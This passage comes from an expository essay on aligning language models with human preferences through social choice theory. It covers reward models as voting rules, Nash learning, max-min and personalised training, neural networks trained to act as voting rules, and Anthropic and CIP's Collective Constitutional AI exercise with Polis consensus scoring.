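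Training the language model on the scores can then exaggerate whatever the reward model has learned. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(k × score), where a larger k gives the scores more influence. Suppose the original model writes A, B and C equally often, and the answers have the scores from the first example. With k = 1, the trained model writes B 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%. With k = 5, it writes B 93% of the time, although most people prefer A. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing "preference collapse".

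### Reward models that overrule everyone

A reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it computes scores from features of the text, using the same weights for every answer. Changing one answer's score therefore changes others. This can break guarantees that the Borda count would otherwise provide.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which a score is a weighted sum of features. They tested two axioms:

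- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers a to b, then a gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences form a ranking without cycles, and some set of weights can produce that ranking, the rule returns it.

Pareto optimality is the unanimity condition from Arrow's theorem, and every standard voting rule meets it. The Borda count fails the second axiom, as the example with 55 and 45 voters shows. Ge and colleagues proved that when scores are weighted sums, Bradley–Terry fitting violates both axioms, as does fitting with many other convex penalties. In their counterexample, which has six answers and two blocs of voters, both blocs prefer one answer to a near-copy of it, but the near-copy gets the higher fitted score.

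*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a smaller example that shows how this can happen, and I have filled in specific numbers here. A single voter gives the first feature a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. The two weights learned in training must have squares that add up to 1.

| Answer | Features | Voter's score | Fitted score |
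|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Y | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Z | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The voter prefers Y to Z, but the fitted scores reverse them. X differs from the other two answers far more than they differ from each other. Because the weights are limited, training reduces the penalty most by widening X's lead rather than by ranking Y above Z. It therefore puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, where Y is slightly worse than Z.

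Ordinary training sets no such limit, but disagreement among voters also keeps the weights small. When voters split over a pair, a large gap in either direction brings a heavy penalty from one side.

Making the reward model more flexible doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto optimality can still fail when the scores are polynomials of any fixed degree, or when they come from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights. The proofs establish that a bad dataset exists, but not how often real data look like that, and the networks are much simpler than a modern reward model.

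Hundreds of annotators are also rarely unanimous. However, the "voters" can be written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and one answer will often be better than another on all three. A Pareto failure then means that the worse answer gets the higher score.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. For first place, it considers every answer that some set of weights could rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most head-to-head contests. It then fills each lower place the same way, keeping the places above it fixed. The rule satisfies both axioms. It also ranks an answer first whenever a majority of voters do, and moving the winner up a voter's ballot never makes it lose.

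The computation is manageable, since the number of small optimisation problems grows with the square of the number of answers. The data are harder to get, because the rule requires knowing which preferences are unanimous and which answer the majority prefers in each pair, while real annotators compare only a tiny fraction of the pairs. The guarantees also assume that each voter's ranking fits some set of weights. Ge and colleagues present the rule as theory and do not claim that it beats existing training methods.

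Developers could instead change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under some further assumptions, weighted-sum scores regain Pareto optimality if the differences between compared answers point evenly in all directions and are equally large, though majority consistency can still fail. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) leave the data unchanged but let each answer's score deviate from the weighted sum. They search for weights that need little deviation and break few unanimous or majority preferences. On a real dataset that records each annotator's labels separately, their weights produced 16.12% fewer violations than a Bradley–Terry fit, a useful gain that still leaves most of the violations.

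### How much benefit training can lose

A method could satisfy these axioms and still leave people badly off. Gölz and colleagues therefore calculate the distortion of training methods, which they define as the average benefit people get from the best possible model divided by the average benefit they get from the trained one, in the worst case over all populations.

Their results assume that each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1. They also assume that each person chooses between answers according to a Bradley–Terry formula, where an answer's score is its benefit to that person multiplied by a number β that is the same for everyone. A higher β means that people more reliably pick the answer that benefits them more. If they choose their worst answer over their best only 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. The analysis covers one prompt at a time, and the headline figures assume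 unlimited comparisons.

Some loss is unavoidable when each person makes only one comparison. Suppose a few people get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest, while everyone else gets a tiny benefit from every answer except the special one. With the right group sizes, every pair splits 50–50, and no voting rule can identify the special answer even though its average benefit is the highest. In the worst case, every method has a distortion of at least

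(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.34 when β is 4.6. For large β it is close to β/2. The table compares a single reward model with Nash learning, a method that trains on head-to-head contests instead of scores.

| Method | Free to change the model's behaviour | Must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
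| Single reward model | Between about β and a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without limit |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

With β at 4.6 and no limit on how far the model can change, Nash learning guarantees at least 43% of the best possible average benefit. The proven guarantee for a single reward model is 18%. Direct preference optimisation, the best-known method without a reward model, is equivalent to training with one in this analysis, so it does no better.

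The worst results come from the second column. Developers normally limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. Suppose most people get a large benefit from answer c, a little from a and none from b, while a tiny minority gets a large benefit from b alone. If nearly all the comparisons set a or b against c, a and b both usually lose, but the minority's votes can give b a slightly better record than a. Now suppose the original model almost never writes c. Training can't make c common within that limit, so the choice is between a and b. The reward model scores b higher, even though b benefits hardly anyone.

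This example depends on people comparing answers that the original model rarely writes. Developers often take the answers from the model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion is in that case. The results also apply outside training, for example to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks language models by fitting the same formula to users' votes. Its top model could in principle serve the average user much worse than a lower-ranked one.

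Developers could have aims other than raising the average benefit. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone 2 units with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness would choose the first. One comparison per person isn't enough to tell the two answers apart. In some models of how people choose, two comparisons per person provide enough information to pursue any such aim. That seems an easy improvement, since annotators typically make many comparisons anyway and developers would only have to record which ones came from the same person.

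### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback does without a single score for each answer. It works as follows:

1. Developers collect comparisons in the usual way.
2. They train a model that reads two answers together and predicts the share of people who would prefer the first. Unlike a set of scores, these predictions can form a cycle.
3. They adjust the language model so that its answers beat those of an opponent, which is usually a version of the same model.
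4. They repeat this, aiming for a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time.

In symbols, training looks for the policy π (a set of probabilities for writing each answer) that achieves

max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′)

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) matches this method to an older voting rule, maximal lotteries, and standard preference training to the Borda count. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other option, or mixture of options, beats it on average.

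If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so it picks A every time in the example with 55 and 45 voters. In the example from Conitzer and colleagues, the 23 voters' preferences form a cycle: A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7. Their maximal lottery picks B 64% of the time, A 27% and C 9%, and it ties exactly with each of the three answers. When the majorities in a cycle are all the same size, each answer gets a third. In an experiment in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a language model given cyclic preferences over three colours learned to name each about 33% of the time.

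One drawback of Nash learning is that the 45 voters who rank A last always get A, while Borda would choose B, which nobody ranks last. If each step up a ranking were worth the same to everyone, B would also provide more total benefit, by 145 units to 110. Nash learning's advantage on distortion applies to the worst case, so Borda can still do better in a particular case. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can. Training is also more complicated because the opponent keeps changing as the model does.

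### Max-min training over groups

Another approach protects the worst-off group. Developers sort annotators into groups, by demographics or by patterns in their choices, and train a reward model for each. They then train a single language model to maximise the lowest of the groups' average scores, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) takes this aim from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

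Suppose the 55 voters get 1 unit from A, 0.5 from B and nothing from C, and the 45 get 1 from B, 0.5 from C and nothing from A. Always choosing B would give the larger group only 0.5. The max-min solution is to choose B two-thirds of the time and A one-third, which gives each group an average of 0.67. This result doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups, so it would be the same with 99 people in one and one person in the other. This protects minorities, but it also means that how the groups are drawn matters a great deal.

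Scores must also be comparable across groups, but Bradley–Terry scores are not. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 1 to all of one group's scores doesn't change the predictions for that group. But if developers add 1 to the larger group's scores in this example, the smaller group always appears worse off, and the model always writes B. Someone has to choose a zero point for each group, because comparisons alone don't determine it.

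The method also takes a lot of computation. *MPO* (2025) reports that it needs several reward models and reinforcement learning updates, and that balancing competing goals makes training unstable.

### Different answers for different groups

A chatbot that has information about its users can give different people different answers. Suppose half of the users get 1 unit of benefit from answer A and none from answer B, and the other half get the reverse. Any policy that treats all users the same gives an average benefit of 0.5, but a chatbot that can distinguish the two groups can give everyone 1.

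The simplest way to do this is to run Nash learning separately for each group, but groups overlap. A user who is a student, a parent and a nurse will still see only one answer. Treating every combination as a separate group doesn't help much, because 20 groups can produce over a million combinations, most of them with hardly any data.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm for overlapping groups that keeps a lottery over answers for each group. When a user arrives, the algorithm combines the lotteries of that user's groups, records the user's choice between two answers, and updates those lotteries. With enough data, every group gets the same distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is free to give, the group's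 distortion approaches 1, which means almost no loss.

They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and evaluating on other people's ratings. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. That group therefore got about 93% of the benefit its own best fixed option would have given it, up from 78%. In an exploratory test with six answers to one question, the method also reduced distortion for every group, although a language model had generated the ratings.

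The amount of data needed barely grows with the number of groups, but it grows quickly as groups get smaller. Covering a group that makes up 1% of users takes about 50 times as many total comparisons as covering one that makes up half. The chatbot also needs information about which groups each user belongs to, both during training and afterwards.

Halpern and colleagues describe a method that doesn't require developers to define groups in advance. It fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the split in preferences across the whole population. A chatbot could show several answers side by side, combine them into a consensus statement, let the user pick a perspective, or choose one of the models at random each time. Halpern and colleagues also warn that a chatbot that adapts to each user may reinforce the user's existing views and narrow what the user reads.

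Giving people different answers works well for a topic like coffee, where one person's choice doesn't affect others, but badly when an answer affects people outside the conversation. A user who wants help building a weapon might be most satisfied with a chatbot that provides it, but other people would bear the harm. As *MaxMin-RLHF* points out, learning a separate reward for each group still leaves open how a single shared model should behave. Stakeholders who disagree about requests like these need a common rule, which personalisation can't provide.

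## Voting rules learned by neural networks

In deep voting, researchers deliberately train a neural network to act as a voting rule, whereas preference training creates one as a side effect. They then test the network against standard voting rules and axioms. An and Du describe several motives for this work. Some attractive rules take too long to compute exactly. Others can break an axiom in theory but may rarely do so on realistic ballots, so it is worth fitting a rule to the ballots people actually cast. Many collective decisions are also now based on a stream of data, such as clicks, instead of a single election.

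### From ballots to a winner

Hornischer and Terzopoulou write a learned voting rule as

F(P) = d(f(e(P)))

The encoder e turns the preference profile P into a list of numbers, the network f turns that list into one score per option, and the decoder d turns the scores into a winner or a set of tied winners.

Numbering the options 1, 2, 3 and so on encodes them poorly. Anil and Bao (2021) suggest in *Learning to Elect* that this is because it puts the options in an arbitrary order, as if option 3 were more like option 4 than like option 1. Both teams instead represent each option as a row of numbers that are all 0 except for a single 1. With four options, A becomes 1, 0, 0, 0 and B becomes 0, 1, 0, 0. A ballot that ranks all four takes 16 numbers, so the 21 ballots on the police question take 336.

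If the rule allows only one winner, the decoder converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and picks the most probable option. If the rule allows ties, the decoder converts each score z separately into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z), and every option above 0.5 wins.

To teach a network the Borda count, researchers generate random profiles, find each profile's Borda winner with ordinary software, and adjust the network's weights to make that winner more probable. They can generate as many examples as they like. Anil and Bao used about 20 million elections, 64 in each of 320,000 training steps.

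### Why the order of the ballots should not matter

A multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network, has separate weights for the first ballot, the second ballot and so on, so shuffling the ballots can change the winner. This violates anonymity, the axiom that the result must not depend on who cast which ballot. Training on every possible order of the ballots is infeasible, since 55 ballots can be arranged in about 10⁷³ ways, so it is easier to build a network whose output doesn't depend on the order. A similar axiom for options, neutrality, requires that if two options swap names on every ballot, they also swap names in the result.

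DeepSets is the simplest such design. One small network processes each ballot separately, using the same weights. The model adds up the results, and a second network computes the scores from the total. The order of the ballots doesn't affect the total, so it doesn't affect the winner either. The Borda count has the same form, since it turns each ballot into points, adds them up, and picks the candidate with the highest total, but in DeepSets, training determines what each ballot adds to the total.

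The ballots in DeepSets interact only through that sum. A Set Transformer lets them interact earlier through attention, which large language models also use. For each ballot, the network calculates how much weight to give every other ballot and mixes in their information in those proportions. After several rounds of this, a final attention step combines everything into one summary. The order of the ballots doesn't affect the summary, because shuffling them only shuffles the intermediate results, and the final step ignores their order. Anil and Bao also tested a graph network, which links every voter to every other and repeatedly adds up information from the linked voters.

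In theory, a large enough network of any of these three kinds can approximate every anonymous voting rule, except when there are ties. All three also accept any number of ballots, while a plain network has a fixed number of input slots.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou enforce neutrality separately by running the network once for every way of relabelling the options, which takes 120 runs for five options. They then translate each set of scores back to the original labels and average them. Li, Shah and Giusti (2026), in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, instead build both anonymity and neutrality into a graph network that has a node for each voter and each option.

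A rule that satisfies both anonymity and neutrality must sometimes return a tie. Suppose one voter prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. Swapping the names of the options gives the same two ballots in a different order. Anonymity requires the winner to stay the same and neutrality requires it to change, so the rule can't pick a single winner.

### Imitating known rules

Anil and Bao trained networks with about 10 million weights each to imitate the plurality, Borda, Copeland, maximin and Kemeny rules on elections with 2 to 99 voters and 2 to 29 options. Maximin elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is the mildest. The Kemeny rule finds the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible, and elects the option at the top. No known method computes this ranking quickly for every election with many options, so a fast approximation would be useful.

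Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024), in *DeepVoting*, made the network much smaller by summarising the ballots first. One of their summaries, or embeddings, counts how many voters put each option in each position. For the 21 ballots on the police question, it looks like this:

| Answer | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
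| D | 0 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

This grid is enough to calculate the Borda count. B, for example, gets 7 × 3 + 9 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 44 points. But it doesn't show that C beats B by 11 to 10, because it doesn't record how many voters put C above B. Two other grids cover head-to-head contests. One records only which option wins each contest, and the other records how many voters prefer each option.

With 11 options, each grid contains 121 numbers, no matter how many people vote. For 44 ballots, the rows of zeros and ones would contain 5,324 numbers. The grids also guarantee anonymity, because they contain ballot counts but no record of who cast each ballot. Matone and colleagues needed only about 100,000 weights and trained on 100,000 random profiles, each with 44 voters and 11 options.

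The table shows how often each network picked the right winner. The DeepVoting column gives the result for the best grid or combination of grids. The comparison is rough because the two studies used elections of different sizes.

| Rule | Plain network | DeepSets | Set Transformer | DeepVoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Borda | 95% | 96% | 99% | 93.4% |
| Copeland | 81% | 83% | 82% | 100% |
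| Maximin | 75% | 78% | 80% | 91.3% |
| Kemeny | 76% | 89% | 94% | Not tested |

DeepVoting's network scored perfectly on Copeland, but the researchers' choice of input made the task much easier. They gave the network a grid of head-to-head results, so it only had to add up each option's wins.

Choosing a suitable grid doesn't guarantee success either. The grid of positions contains everything the Borda count needs, but the network trained on it found the Borda winner only 8.6% of the time, no better than guessing among 11 options. Instant runoff was the hardest rule to learn, with a best score of 44.6%. None of the grids contains enough information to work out which candidate every ballot transfers to after its first choice is eliminated.

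A network can also learn a different rule from the one in its training data. Hornischer and Terzopoulou cite an experiment by Burka and colleagues, who trained plain networks on small samples of elections decided by plurality. With three options and seven voters, the network's choices matched plurality 86% of the time and the Borda count 95%.

### Searching for the most beneficial option

Anil and Bao also trained networks to predict which option would benefit voters most in total, rather than to copy a known voting rule. They generated values for how much each voter would benefit from each option, then derived each voter's ranking from those values. The networks received only the rankings. When all patterns of benefit were equally likely, the best network found the option with the highest total benefit 69% of the time, compared with 56% for the Borda count and 42% for plurality.

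Theorists already knew which rule maximises average benefit. It gives each position on a ballot points equal to the average benefit that voters get from options in that position. With three options and all patterns of benefit equally likely, those averages are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18. This is equivalent to awarding 3, 1 and 0 points, whereas the Borda count awards 2, 1 and 0. In the experiment, the 3-1-0 rule found the best option 65% of the time. This is slightly less often than the network, because the rule maximises average benefit rather than the chance of picking the best option.

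A network is more useful when there is no known formula for the best way to pursue an aim, such as maximizing total benefit with a penalty for inequality. For that aim, the networks found the best option 65% or 66% of the time, compared with 58% for the Borda count. When voters had no strong preferences, the gap narrowed to between one and four percentage points. These results depend on the assumed pattern of benefits, which nobody observes in a real election.

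### Accurate networks that break axioms

Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested whether a network that nearly always picks the Borda winner also shares the Borda count's good properties, using up to 77 voters and 7 options. They used a plain network, a convolutional network that treats the profile as an image, and a word-embedding network that treats each ranking as a word and the profile as a sentence. The word-embedding network averages its words, so it satisfies anonymity by design.

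When trained to imitate plurality, the word-embedding network was wrong in only 4.6% of elections but violated neutrality in 19.5%, meaning that renaming the options changed which one won. The other two networks often violated anonymity as well. All three always satisfied Pareto optimality.

The neutrality test is much stricter than the accuracy test because a network passes only if its answer stays consistent across 50 relabellings of the same profile. If a network with a 4.6% error rate made errors independently across relabellings, it would pass in less than 10% of elections. This one passed in about 80%, so its errors must be concentrated in certain profiles. Plurality itself always passes, however, and the network's failures are unfair to any candidate who loses because of a label.

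An and Du suggest several explanations for the gap. Near a close result, one changed ballot can switch the winner, and a network can easily put the boundary between winners in slightly the wrong place. Some axioms matter only in rare profiles that the training data may not include. Most axioms also compare the result with what would have happened with different ballots, while ordinary training uses one profile at a time.

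Hornischer and Terzopoulou found that adding copies of the training elections with the voters or options relabelled did not reliably improve neutrality or anonymity compared with adding the same number of new elections. But the copies reduced the need for original data. Two of the three networks stayed almost as accurate when only 10% of the training elections were original and 90% were relabelled copies. That could help anyone training on real ballots, which are scarce.

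### Training on the axioms themselves

Hornischer and Terzopoulou had more success when they dropped the example winners and trained directly on axioms. To do this, they turned each axiom into a loss function that measures how badly the network violates it. The one for Pareto optimality is

L = sum of p(b), over all pairs (a, b) where every voter prefers a to b

Here p(b) is the probability the network assigns to b winning. On the police question, all 21 voters prefer B to D, and this is the only unanimous preference. If the network gives D a probability of 0.3, the loss is 0.3, and training adjusts the weights to push the loss towards zero. A network could avoid this loss by never choosing a winner, so a second loss penalises it when no option reaches a probability of 0.5. A third penalises it for giving the win to any option other than the Condorcet winner, if there is one.

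They trained a word-embedding network on these three losses, with up to 55 voters and 5 options, and averaged its scores over all relabellings. The network had about 46,000 weights and could be trained on a laptop. The table shows how often it and some standard rules satisfied two axioms when all rankings were equally likely. The average also includes anonymity, neutrality and Pareto optimality, which every rule in the table always satisfied. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Stable Voting is a recent rule that starts by discarding the narrowest majorities in each cycle.

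| Rule | Elects the Condorcet winner | Independence | Average of five axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 80.2% | 28.5% | 81.8% |
| Borda | 95.5% | 37.2% | 86.5% |
| Copeland | 100% | 28.0% | 85.6% |
| Black's rule | 100% | 35.2% | 87.1% |
| Stable Voting | 100% | 43.0% | 88.6% |
| Learned rule | 96.8% | 41.2% | 87.6% |

The learned rule is close to the best known rules but not identical to any of them. Compared with each of the five rules it most resembled, it chose a different set of winners in about 9% of profiles or more. Each figure in the table comes from 400 sampled profiles, so small differences mean little. Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect score for any rule, and no rule satisfied independence even half the time.

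Matone and colleagues used a similar method to repair networks that already imitated known rules. They added a penalty for violating participation, which they calculated by removing each voter in turn and checking whether that voter would prefer the new result. Before this training, the network that imitated Copeland had an average penalty of 0.222. Afterwards, the penalty was 0.000 on 1,056 test profiles, and the network still behaved almost exactly like Copeland.

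Finding zero participation violations in the test doesn't guarantee that the repaired network always satisfies participation. With at least 4 options and 12 voters, no rule can satisfy participation and also elect every Condorcet winner, so the network must miss some Condorcet winners or violate participation in profiles outside the test. A network can also score zero without choosing winners well. The network trained on instant runoff had no violations even before repair, although it found the right winner only about 11% of the time. Its output probably depended so little on the ballots that nobody could gain by staying home.

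The same approach could change the rule hidden in preference training. An and Du describe a penalty for each comparison of

1 / (1 + e^(Δ/τ))

where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's, and τ is a small positive number. As τ shrinks, the penalty approaches 0 if the scores agree with the person's choice and 1 if they don't. Training then minimises the number of disagreements, which is what the Kemeny rule does. Suppose again that 55 people rank three answers A-B-C and 45 rank them B-C-A. The ranking A-B-C contradicts 90 of their pairwise preferences and B-A-C contradicts 100, so A comes first. The usual Bradley–Terry penalty puts B first. The drawback is that the new penalty is almost flat except where the two scores are close, which makes training harder.

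### A learned rule that people voted for

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to win votes with a rule for sharing out money in a four-player investment game. In each round, one player gets 10 coins and the other three each get the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Everyone decides how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%, and the rule divides the fund among the players. If the rule always divides the fund equally, players get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put in, so they have a reason to keep their coins, and contributions fall over time.

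The researchers first recorded people playing the game. They trained virtual players to imitate how those people contributed and voted, then trained the network by trial and error to win the virtual players' votes. They tested the resulting rule on new people, added the new data, and repeated the process.

In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to use for a few more paid rounds. Each rule's chance of being used equaled its share of the vote, so nobody could gain by voting dishonestly.

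| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Payment in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Payment in proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| A network trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The referees were 61 former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. The learned rule did worst against a rule that paid players according to the share of their own coins they contributed. When the three poorer players had only 2 or 4 coins each, the learned rule got 47.4% of the vote, which is not reliably different from an even split.

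The learned rule also rewards people for the share of their own coins they contribute, but pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. The network trained on self-interested virtual players instead paid mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the richer one. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left the group with less money, so the rule lost the majority's vote.

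In the paper's preprint, Koster and colleagues warn that training for majority support could still harm minorities in other settings. They also say their results don't support "AI government". They present the method as a way to design policies, with elected representatives then deciding whether to adopt them.

### Would these rules work in real elections?

Anil and Bao trained their networks only on artificial elections, then tested them on real rankings of films, sushi and puzzles. The networks imitated all five rules with at least 96% accuracy, and they did better on the harder rules than they had with artificial data. But the real elections were probably easier, because the films and puzzles had only three or four options, real opinions often produce clearer winners, and each sample had at most 99 voters.

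Larger elections can be harder. The Set Transformer, trained on elections with up to 99 voters, matched maximin in 83% of elections with fewer than 50 voters but only 74% of those with 150 to 199. Its accuracy on the Borda count stayed at 99%.

DeepVoting's results on real preferences were also mixed. The network that imitated Copeland worked almost perfectly on them. For the network that imitated Borda, the average error per option rose from 0.028 on artificial elections to 0.109 on real ones. Giving all 11 options the same chance of winning would produce an error of about 0.165, so the network lost much of its advantage over that baseline. Matone and colleagues describe their networks as generalising very effectively, which seems too generous for Borda.

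Votes on AI behaviour would differ even more from the training data. These networks need every voter to rank every option, whereas people in OpenAI's consultation ranked four answers to each of a handful of prompts. An and Du list as unsolved both how to prove that a learned rule has good properties and how to keep those properties when the electorate changes. Anil and Bao themselves caution against relying on such models before someone has studied their worst-case behaviour.

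### Accepting a rule that nobody can read

People who lose a vote can reasonably ask why. In one of Hornischer and Terzopoulou's examples, eight voters rank five options. The Borda count elects b over a by 21 points to 20, and the Copeland rule and several others also elect b. The learned rule elects a because the network gives it a probability of 0.51, compared with 0.49 for b. Anyone could rerun the network and confirm those numbers, but they are not a reason that b's supporters could assess or dispute. Justifying the result by saying that a was the first choice of three voters and the second choice of two would be making up an explanation afterwards.

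Voters in ordinary single-winner elections seem to have little reason to accept a learned rule. Black's rule can be stated in one sentence, always elects the Condorcet winner, and scores within a point of the learned rule on average. Matone and colleagues agree that using a standard rule directly may often be better. They see a stronger case for learned rules in recommender systems, where speed and a measurable goal may matter more than an explanation.

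Koster and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can choose between rules they have never read if they can try both. Players voted on the rules without seeing the formulas, so they had to judge them by experience, and most preferred the learned one. But they were dividing small sums in a game of about half an hour. Voters in a real decision about AI might get no trial period, and a bad rule might cause harm only in rare cases.

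To be fair, learned rules should be compared with the reward models that companies already use as well as with simple rules. Those reward models are also learned voting rules that the public can't read. A network whose designers have built in anonymity and tested the other axioms would improve on one that nobody has checked.

A more promising approach than having a network run the election is to have it suggest a rule that people then write down, debate and test. Koster and colleagues could do this because their network had no memory of earlier rounds, so its whole policy fits on a chart showing how the division of the fund depends on what richer and poorer players contribute. A legislature could debate whether half is the right threshold for a payment. Most networks are harder to summarise. An and Du mention work that approximates voting rules with decision trees, but they list reliably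 extracting readable rules as an open problem. A simplified version is also a new rule, so it would need its own tests.

A language model can write the rule directly as a program, which avoids the extraction step. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, did this for votes on how to spend public money. Their system keeps a collection of candidate programs, scores each one on past votes, and prompts a language model to write new programs based on the better ones. The score rewards total benefit to voters and penalises unfairness to groups. For example, suppose 20% of voters all approve of a park and a clinic, and 20% of the budget would pay for both. Each of those voters should then benefit at least as much from the final list of projects as from the park and the clinic.

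On more than 600 real budget votes from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands, the resulting rules generally produced more total benefit than existing proportional rules and were about as fair. They produced more benefit partly because the Method of Equal Shares, a leading proportional rule, typically leaves some of the budget unspent. Residents or their representatives could read a rule's program line by line before adopting it, although most of them might still find a long program hard to follow.

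Somebody still has to decide what the search should aim for. Here, the researchers chose the measure of fairness and how heavily to penalise violations of it. A different penalty could have produced different rules. An and Du ask who should make such choices for learned rules in general, and how the public could challenge them.

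## Voting on written principles for an AI model

Anyone can read a principle such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and agree or disagree with it, whereas few people can inspect a learned voting rule. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, asked about a thousand Americans to write and vote on such principles. They then trained a language model on the resulting principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe it was the first model trained on principles that the public had chosen.

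The exercise used Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022. The list of written principles used in this method is called a constitution. CIP saw the method as a promising way to give the public direct influence over a model's behaviour.

### Collecting statements and votes

The sample matched the US adult population on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, which the survey company's tools did not cover. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted a lot of spam. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter excluded a large part of the public.

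Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers started the list with 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The paper reports 1,002 participants, but its two opinion groups add up to 1,094, which better fits its average of 34 votes per person.

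Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. Someone who cast 34 votes therefore gave an opinion on only about one statement in eight.

### Scoring agreement across groups

Polis doesn't simply rank statements by how many people agree with them. It first sorts the voters into groups that tend to vote alike:

1. It arranges the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and fills each blank with the average vote on that statement.
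2. It uses principal component analysis, a standard way of simplifying data, to place everyone on a flat map where people with similar votes are close together.
3. It divides the map into clusters by assigning each person to the nearest of several centres, moving each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeating until the clusters settle.

In this exercise, Polis found two groups, with 708 and 386 members. It then calculated a score for each statement s:

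score(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

Each P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. In *Group Informed Consensus*, The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, suggests estimating it as ("agree" votes + 1) / (all votes + 2). This treats a group that hasn't voted on a statement as evenly split.

Suppose there is one group of 70 people and one of 30, and everyone votes on two statements.

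| Statement | Agree in group of 70 | Agree in group of 30 | Total who agree | Cross-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the common good before individual liberty | 63 (90%) | 6 (20%) | 69 | 0.18 |
| Present both sides of political questions | 42 (60%) | 21 (70%) | 63 | 0.42 |

Both statements have majority support, and the first ranks higher in a simple count. The second has a much higher cross-group score because most of the smaller group opposes the first. The table uses plain percentages, and the adjusted estimates would change the scores only slightly, to 0.19 and 0.41.

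Someone then has to choose the minimum score for including a statement. Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted the two lists to be similar in length so that the same training method would work on both. The resulting cutoff was 0.723, which a statement could reach with 85% support in each group.

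The Computational Democracy Project intends the score to prevent a "tyranny of the majority", since even a small group can block a statement if its members unite against it. But this protects only minorities that Polis identifies as groups. Suppose a tenth of voters reject a statement that everyone else supports. If those voters are spread evenly across two groups, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the statement passes. If they form a third group, the score is 0. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is fair when the clustering misses a minority.

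Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, also point out that the score can, oddly, be higher when support is less even across groups. Suppose 60 of 100 people agree with a statement, again with groups of 70 and 30. If 60% of each group agree, the score is 0.36. If the whole smaller group agrees but only 30 people in the larger one do, the score is 0.43, even though most of the larger group doesn't support the statement. Remesh, a similar platform, scores a statement by its approval in the least favourable group, so the first case would score higher there, by 0.60 to 0.43.

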